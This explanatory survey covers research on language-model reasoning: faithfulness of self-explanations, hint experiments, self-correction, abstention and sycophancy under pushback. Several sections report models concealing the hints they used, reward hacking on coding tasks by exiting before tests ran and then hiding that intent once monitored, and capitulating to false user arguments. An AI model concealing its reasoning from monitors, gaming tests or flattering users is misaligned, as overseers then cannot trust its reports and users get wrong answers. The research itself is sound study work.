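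Models can struggle even with definitions when they have to check one instead of writing it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every model tested accepted. In 62 of them, the change was structural, such as leaving out a necessary part. One definition of "conversational" no longer mentioned the user, so it would also cover two machines talking to each other. The paper notes that people could easily miss that omission too.

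### How a model added 36 and 59

To test whether a model's report of its own reasoning is faithful, researchers need independent evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got such evidence by studying the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They built an easier-to-interpret approximation of the model from "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features influenced one another, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test these findings.

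The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But when they traced how the model computed the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

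The model's explanation of its addition fully justifies the answer, is easy to follow and includes every step a reader would need. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the last two qualities legibility and coverage. It distinguishes them from faithfulness, which the explanation lacks because it doesn't describe how the model did the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a different part of the training process shaped how it adds, so the explanation need not match the method.

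The last-digit table affects the model's output. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from about 1960, so the model has to add 36 to a year ending in 9 to get the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

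The evidence that nothing else contributed is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small fraction of what happens, so it could have missed a carrying step. But studies of other models also found methods unlike the schoolbook one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them in a way that resembles turning the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving the hand 9 hours forward from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circles. The model uses this mechanism even to find which month comes six months after August.

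A model's internal reasoning can also resemble the explanation a person would give. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A shortcut linking Dallas directly to Austin was also active, so a report that gave only the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin would be true but incomplete. Queloz and Beckmann emphasise that several groups of mechanisms may each be enough to produce an answer, in which case no single group is "the" reason for it.

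### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Haiku gave its account of the addition after it had answered. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because it comes before the answer and the model reads it while writing the rest. If Haiku had first written out the column addition, the written digits could have contributed to the result.

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys earlier experiments that cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example,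 it might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models mention the hints they use. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The researchers adjusted their figures for answers that would have changed by chance.

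The study used six kinds of hint. Some were harmless, such as a visual mark next to an answer or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Others involved something improper, such as grading code that revealed the answer or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For improper hints alone, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

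Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained a model further on difficult problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

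#### How much do the rates tell us?

A model can take a hint with almost no reasoning, so it may have nothing to write down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this objection in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). They used hints that took work to decode and found that models almost always wrote out the decoding. The low rates from the Anthropic study therefore apply best to small influences on an answer, such as the opinion of an authority, and do not imply that three quarters of a long calculation is invented.

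Such small influences can matter a lot, because a professor's mistaken opinion can change a diagnosis as easily as an exam answer. The models in the Anthropic study also reasoned at length about the questions, so a reader would have had no obvious reason to suspect that a hint had determined the answer.

Planted hints probably make models look less faithful than they would in ordinary use, since every question counted in the results contains a hint that the model can fail to mention. Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than older ones. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which they mentioned hints about a user's opinion substantially more often than similar models without long reasoning. The study of contradictory questions found a similar improvement, though reasoning models were still not entirely faithful.

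### Reasoning that is not written down

The argument that hard reasoning has to appear in writing depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and worked out that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin, without writing down any steps. If later models can do longer reasoning this way, they may be able to decode hints silently that models in 2025 decoded in writing.

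Training can also change what a model writes about its reasoning without changing what it does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that rewarding or penalising the chain of thought might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had described a case of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run. When they penalised written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out but still cheated often.

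A developer who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning. Their experiment covered only programming tasks, so it does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere. One would expect the same direction, though, because a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn.

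*Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that training a model's final answers to look good could also affect its reasoning, even if the reasoning isn't penalized directly, because the same parts of the model often produce both.

Rewarding models for justifications carries less of this risk. DeepSeek rewarded its prover for assessing its own proofs accurately, and a verifier could compare each assessment with the proof. There is no such text to compare with a model's report of how it reached an answer, so checking the report requires an experiment like the one with hints, or an examination of the model's internals.

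### People misreport their reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have little access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The rightmost pair was chosen by 40% of shoppers and the leftmost by only 12%. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

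Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from common beliefs about what causes what. People who only hear a situation described often give the same reasons as those who were in it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something very similar about addition, where the model repeated the usual account of how people add. An unfaithful report is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot reason, unless we also take the shoppers' inaccurate reports as evidence that they cannot reason.

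The comparison with people does not make a model's report more reliable. When the true cause of a decision matters, people do not just take each other's word for it. Medical researchers, for example, hide from doctors which patients received a drug, because a doctor can sincerely believe he is impartial and still be biased. Models are easier to test than people in one respect. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of people, since a shopper who had already seen the stockings could not see them again for the first time. Researchers can repeatedly give a model the same question with and without a hint, because it does not remember earlier runs.

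*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the true cause of a model's answer often doesn't matter, because people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make sense of the answer, not a trace of the mechanism behind it. They can judge those reasons on their merits. The schoolbook method shows that 36 + 59 = 95, whatever happened inside the model, and a proof can be valid even if the system found it by luck.

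This reply holds if the reader can judge the reasons. For a reader who cannot, a convincing justification is evidence for an answer only if the model would have found it harder to write one for a wrong answer. Suppose such a reader finds 90% of a model's arguments for right answers convincing, and 60% of its arguments for wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of only 1.5. The hint experiments suggest that models can often argue for whichever answer they are given, which is a reason to expect a low factor for readers without expertise.

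### Which explanation is needed for which purpose

A student needs a good explanation of the subject more than an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) proposes that people use the concept of understanding partly to decide whom to learn from. A child learning to add is helped more by the schoolbook method than by a description of the two paths Claude uses. But a tutor also has to judge the pupil's own examples, and the 2025 models that defined concepts almost perfectly misclassified about a quarter of the examples they were given. A school should test a model on marking pupils' work, as well as on giving definitions, before relying on it as a tutor.

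A justification is enough when someone can check it and only the conclusion matters, as when a mathematician reads a proof or an engineer follows a calculation line by line.

A faithful report of a model's reasoning matters when people decide whether to trust the model on the next case. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model names the right disease and cites the right symptoms, but it took the diagnosis from a colleague's guess in the referral letter. The justification is sound and the patient gets the right treatment. The doctor may then trust the model with a patient whose letter contains a wrong guess, and the model may repeat that guess.

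Faithfulness also matters to people who want to change or contest a decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives income as the reason, finding a better-paid job won't help the applicant get the loan, and they may never learn that they could challenge the use of their postcode. Developers trying to stop a model from taking shortcuts have the same problem, since they may fix the reason it gives and leave the real one in place. A model's own account is a useful lead, but the bank or the developer should test it by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes.

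## Asking a model to review its own answer: experiments on self-correction

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without tools, correct answers or outside feedback. Anyone can ask for this with a prompt like "check your work". According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, the hope is that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. People use models to check proofs for the same reason. In the best-known early experiments, however, reviewing usually made the answers worse.

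### Review with and without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). For GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, they first asked the model for an answer, then gave it the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and in a third prompt asked it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found.

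Earlier papers reported large gains from this kind of review, but their experiments used the answer key to determine when to stop, so a model continued reviewing only while its answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the experiment that way and then again without the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | Up to two reviews, with key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
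|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday life | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, combining facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday life | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, combining facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy cannot fall when an answer key keeps the model from revising right answers. The key also helps a model that cannot find any of its own mistakes. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so once one is ruled out, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, a second guess among the remaining three raises the total to half. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

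Huang and colleagues give an example of a review that worked. Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first removed the four absent friends and then multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags and $18. Its review identified the misapplied 0.75 and gave the right answer, 12 bags and $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation and changed the answer to a wrong one.

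Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, much as a user's objection does. More neutral wording lowered scores less. When the prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its score on word problems went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. For the stronger models, the evidence that review lowers accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The score of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two reviews with the same wording.

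Huang and colleagues found two other ways a test can make review look better than it is. The first is to ignore how many responses the review uses. When three copies of a ChatGPT model criticised one another's answers, producing nine responses in all, they got 83.0% of the word problems right, while a simple majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%. The second is to leave part of the task out of the first prompt. In an earlier study, models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and review raised the share of words they used from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly said to use all the words. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, first attempts used 81.8% of the words, and review lowered this to 75.1%.

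### When a review pays

Suppose a share p of a model's first answers are right. A review fixes a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pb.

If a model gets 90% of its answers right, and reviewing them corrects 30% of the wrong answers but changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 88.5%. This is because, out of 100 answers, the review corrects 3 and makes 4.5 wrong. If the model initially gets only half its answers right, the same review corrects 15 and makes 2.5 wrong, so accuracy rises to 62.5%.

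The review breaks even when (1 − p)r = pb, or

r/b = p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is right. In the example, r/b is 6, so review leaves accuracy unchanged when those odds are 6 to 1, an accuracy of 85.7%. At that ratio, review helps models that start below 85.7% and harms those that start above it. To gain from review, a model that is right 99% of the time has to fix its wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which it breaks its right ones. If it fixes 30% of its wrong answers, it can break no more than about 0.3% of its right ones.

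Repeating the review doesn't solve this problem. If r and b stayed the same in every round, accuracy would move towards the break-even point from above or below, so even a model that started at 99% would end up near 85.7%. GPT-4's decline on word problems, from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%, fits this pattern. GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday questions fell sharply and then recovered slightly, which doesn't fit, so the rates evidently can change between rounds.

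### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Fixing a mistake takes up to three steps. In the party problem, GPT-3.5 had to detect that $18 was wrong, locate where it had accounted for the absent guests a second time, and repair the calculation. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately. Each of three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then reviewed its wrong answers.

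| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed on review | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 answers but identified only 15 as wrong in a separate detection test, so at least 28 of the answers it fixed were ones it had marked correct. A model can do this by solving the problem again from the start without finding the original mistake. GPT-3.5, by contrast, identified most of its errors but fixed about a quarter.

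The hint was the model's own guess at which step was faulty. It made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse, presumably because it often pointed to the wrong step. Li concludes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with a hint and five without. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had found that models can correct a mistake when given its location, and that they self-correct poorly because they fail to find the mistake. The two results are consistent if models benefit from the true location but are misled by their own guesses.

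Li's figures should be treated with some caution. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were already old in January 2026. Li's main conclusion, that the most accurate model corrects the smallest share of its errors, depends on five repairs out of 30, and the other two models' rates fall well within the margin of error (6% to 35%). The models also reviewed only wrong answers, so the experiment measures r but not b. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors, but that would mean little if it also called most right answers wrong.

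### Which tasks benefit

If the difficulty is finding errors, review should help most where errors are easy to find. In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The clearest case in these experiments is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must choose values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false". Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only means going down the list. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answer to a wrong one, and no model made that mistake on more than about 2 answers in 100. When review spoils no right answers (b = 0), the break-even accuracy is 100%, so review cannot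 lower accuracy.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it changed 12.75% of them from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% had been right initially, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task is to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify gained more from review (a correlation of 0.65). Accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 percentage points on logic-grid puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations.

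These results are good evidence that the benefit depends on the task, but little evidence of how often review helps in general, because Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they expected it to help. The size of the gain on SAT is also uncertain, because the review prompt included an instruction to check the conditions one by one and the first prompt did not. Huang and colleagues had criticised earlier work for a similar imbalance. A fairer comparison would include that instruction in both prompts.

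*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported even larger gains on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One method of self-review raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. But the first score was below the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. Something besides faulty reasoning was probably lowering it, and the review may simply have corrected that problem. The prompting method that Huang and colleagues had used on word problems and everyday questions did much less for these newer models. It raised the average score on word problems by half a point and lowered the score on everyday questions by almost four points.

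### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss an error in its own work that it can find elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model can then continue. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the wrong answer, 3, appears in one of these two places. The model corrected the user at length, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

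Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, on trivial questions like this one and on harder mathematics. To calculate a model's "blind spot", Tsui divided its success rate on errors in its own reply by its success rate on the same errors in the user's message, then subtracted the result from one. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

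The models could fix the same error elsewhere, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. The error's position may explain it, rather than the bias in favour of a model's own work that the term "blind spot" suggests. When the error is in the user's message, the model still has to write a reply, but when it is in the model's own reply, that reply already looks finished and the model would usually end it there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate who wrote the error from where it appears. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which fits the positional explanation well, because a reply that ends in "Wait" no longer looks finished.

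Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers commonly train chat models on polished example answers, most of which contain no "wait", "hold on" or similar word. In one set of examples written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 170 such words. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of those examples were not mathematical, but the test was largely mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of reconsidering more than any new mathematical skill.

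The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors, many of them obvious. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests that the blind spot explains only a small share of the real mistakes models leave uncorrected, and that they would miss most of them in someone else's work too. The mistakes they did catch give some support to harnesses that pass a draft to a separate critic.

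### Backtracking before the answer

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same problem many times. It gets no reward when it makes a mistake and carries on to a wrong answer, but it is rewarded when it makes the mistake, writes "wait", and redoes the step to reach the right answer. Training therefore makes backtracking more common, even if nobody has marked the mistake or shown the model how to fix it. Other models can learn to backtrack by imitation. Two Llama models trained on 600,000 examples of such reasoning had blind spots 84% smaller on average than the models they came from.

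Models may have much of this skill before they are trained to reason. After a planted error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, and adding "Wait" raised this to 90%. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 91% without the extra word. But every reply in this test contained an error, so "Wait" worked rather like the answer key in the early experiments, prompting the model to look again only when there was an error to find. A model that has learned to backtrack must determine for itself when to do so. The test also doesn't show how many right answers "Wait" would have turned wrong.

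Correcting a draft before answering differs from correcting an answer on request. While still reasoning, a model can try a second method and compare the results, without any hint that something is wrong. A later request to review the answer gives the model such a hint but no new information about the problem. Training may also have prepared the model only for correcting drafts, because a reward that depends on the final answer encourages corrections made before that answer but not a review afterwards.

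A model that rereads its drafts before answering also leaves different errors for a later review to find. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 drafts are wrong, 30 because of slips it would notice on rereading and 10 because it misreads the problem the same way every time. If it answers without rereading, it gets 60 right, and a review could raise this to 90. If it rereads each draft before answering, it starts at 90, and a review fixes none of the remaining 10. In an experiment like Huang and colleagues', the model that rereads would look incapable of self-correction, although it has already corrected 30 errors.

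Li's results may have a similar explanation. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, while 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic.

Strong models mostly show the expected small gains. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro started at 84.00%, corrected 4.00 answers in every 100 and changed 2.93 from right to wrong, which brought it to 85.07%. It therefore corrected 25% of its errors and lost 3.5% of its right answers. At those rates, the formula gives no net gain at a starting accuracy of about 88%. The improvement is around four questions and could easily be chance. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a net gain of 1.2 percentage points but abandoned 27% of its right answers. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, with little reasoning to support them.

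Tie and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models gain little from added review and take much longer. But while DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, barely changed, the smaller QwQ improved on most of the tests.

None of these experiments includes a model from the second half of 2026, so they may understate how well current models review their work on request. Developers can train models to do this, as DeepSeek did with its 2025 prover.

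### Withholding an answer

A model can also decline to give an answer if it detects that the answer may be wrong, even if it can't locate the error or correct it. This is the most useful form of self-checking when the answer is a fact the model has to recall, such as a date, because rereading the answer won't supply a fact the model can't recall.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because not answering is better than answering wrongly. Another model then sorts the replies into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is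 partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. If a model gets 80 questions in 100 right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 8, its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%, although only 13% of the answers it gave (12 of 92) were wrong.

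When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% and Grok 4 a rate of 64%, and both got 39% of the questions right. A revised version in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not strictly comparable. In autumn 2026 they ranged from 4% to 59%:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
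| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the 50% and 11% from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and both 4% figures from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other scores. It got 79% of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right.

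Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and net score on the test, but also one of the higher hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is useful only alongside reasonable accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key also make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model gets most questions right. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for a quarter of Claude Fable 5.2's apparent errors.

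Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. Whether either figure can be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on what OpenAI counted.

The hallucination rate depends on how cautious a model is as well as on how well it judges its own answers. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their guesses at the other 40 are right one time in four. Both can identify which of their answers are guesses. One model guesses anyway, gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and has a hallucination rate of 100%. The other declines all 40 and has a rate of 0%. The net score penalises wrong answers, as First Proof's October marking did, so the cautious model scores 60 and the other scores 40.

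A model that gives low-confidence answers when told to answer only if confident has not followed the instruction, and users who cannot check its answers are worse off. To fix this, a developer needs to know whether the model fails to identify its low-confidence answers or identifies them and gives them anyway. Researchers could find out by asking each model how likely each of its answers is to be right, and by making it answer the questions it had declined. If those answers were right almost as often as the ones it chose to give, the model's choice of which answers to withhold would be little better than chance.

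## Telling a model it is wrong: experiments on pushback

Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, had ChatGPT solve a problem, then face a user arguing for a wrong solution. ChatGPT often gave in, even when the user's argument was absurd. Researchers call a user's objection pushback, whether or not the user gives a reason. A model capitulates when it gives up a correct answer after pushback that offers no good reason to change it. Capitulation is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than say what is true.

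Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly. Another copy of ChatGPT wrote a wrong solution to each and then played a user who believed it. The model and the user discussed each question in two separate conversations, one starting with the model's solution and one with the user's. Each conversation lasted a couple of rounds, with the stated aim of finding the right answer together. The model failed if the two ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

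In one problem, Greta has 12 brownies that she baked, 6 from her office and 48 from her friends, and her guests eat 18. ChatGPT correctly answered 48. The simulated user replied that the original 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies", so 480 were left. ChatGPT apologised for its supposed mistake and agreed on 480.

The table gives the share of questions on which a model failed in at least one of the two conversations. The GPT-4 figures come from smaller samples.

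| Questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Formal logic (PrOntoQA) | 79.2% | 19.0% |
| Everyday reasoning (StrategyQA) | 22.8% | 8.7% |

Uncertainty about the answer explains little of this. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT solve each problem nine more times, and it still failed to defend its answer 35.1% of the time on the word problems it got right in every attempt. In half of the 30 failures they read closely, it apologised and accepted the user's claim. In most of the others, it argued about minor points and missed the main error.

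Both models are long out of date. The design also has a weakness that later studies tried to fix. The user was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. Wang and colleagues recognised this and decided against instructing the model to defend itself more. Judging a model's response to pushback requires knowing how much weight the objection deserves.

### What an objection is worth

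Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of its answers and is right 90% of the time. Users object to 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they object to 18 of the 90 right ones and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. So 18 of the 26 answers they object to, or about 69%, are right. An objection should lower the model's confidence from 90% to about 69%, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

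This is an application of Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the objection = odds before × (share of right answers objected to) / (share of wrong answers objected to).

In the example, odds of 9 to 1 become 9 × 0.2/0.8, or 2.25 to 1. If users object to everything, both shares are 100% and the odds stay at 9 to 1, so an objection should not change the model's confidence in its answer.

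A model that reversed its answer at every objection would lose 18 right answers and gain at most 8, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 80% or less. An objection is a much better reason to check an answer than to reverse it. As with unprompted review, whether checking improves accuracy depends on the odds that the answer is right, which are 9 to 1 before the objection and 2.25 to 1 after it. If a model is four times as likely to fix a wrong answer by checking it as to break a right one, checking every answer would lower its accuracy, but checking only the answers that users object to would raise it.

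A second objection from the same person is much weaker evidence that the answer is wrong than the first, because someone who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not the answer is right. An independent objection from a second person should lower the model's confidence to 36%.

These rates matter most when the model cannot evaluate the objection on its merits. If a user points out a real mistake, the model should correct its answer even if that user is usually wrong. A plainly false objection, such as the claim that 66 brownies are 660 individual brownies, should not affect the answer.

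*BASIL* (2025) tests for sycophancy by comparing how much a model's probabilities change when it learns something with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. Most other experiments just count changed answers. In them, the model also tends to meet an objection to every answer, or only to the right ones, so a bare objection carries no information in the test. In ordinary use it usually does, so it is reasonable for a model to lose some confidence in its answer during these experiments.

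### Changes for the better and for the worse

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions to each of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for 3,000 initial queries. When a model answered correctly, they argued for a wrong answer, and when it answered incorrectly, they argued for the right one. The weakest of their four types of rebuttal only told the model that it was wrong. The other three added, in turn, a claim to authority, a justification, and an invented citation with an abstract. Some rebuttals followed the model's answer in the same conversation, and others opened a new one.

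After discarding irrelevant replies and refusals, Fanous and colleagues had 15,345 responses to analyse. Adding up their counts gives the following totals.

| | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 4,853 | 531 |
| Medicine | 1,826 | 1,719 |
| Share of all responses | 43.52% | 14.66% |

The paper's headline sycophancy rate of 58.19% is the sum of the two shares in the bottom row. It includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, which Fanous and colleagues call "progressive sycophancy", although a good reasoner should accept a correct argument. Quoting the figure as the rate at which models capitulate therefore overstates that rate about fourfold.

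The 14.66% is a share of all responses, including those that began with a wrong answer, so it understates the share of right answers that models gave up. If half of the responses had begun with a right answer, models would have given up 29% of those answers.

In algebra, about 90% of the changes were improvements, whereas in medicine nearly half were for the worse. A model can check an algebraic claim by working it out, but it often has to take a medical claim on trust. Changes that followed an invented citation were the most likely to be for the worse. Fanous and colleagues had GPT-4o grade all the answers and had people check only 20 of its grades in each subject, so the exact figures are uncertain.

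*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) scores a model on accepting good corrections as well as resisting bad ones. It has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. It also makes correct suggestions to measure "correction selectivity", the ability to accept these while rejecting the wrong ones. Sinha tested seven assistants and found that a model's willingness to change its answer does not by itself mean it is selective.

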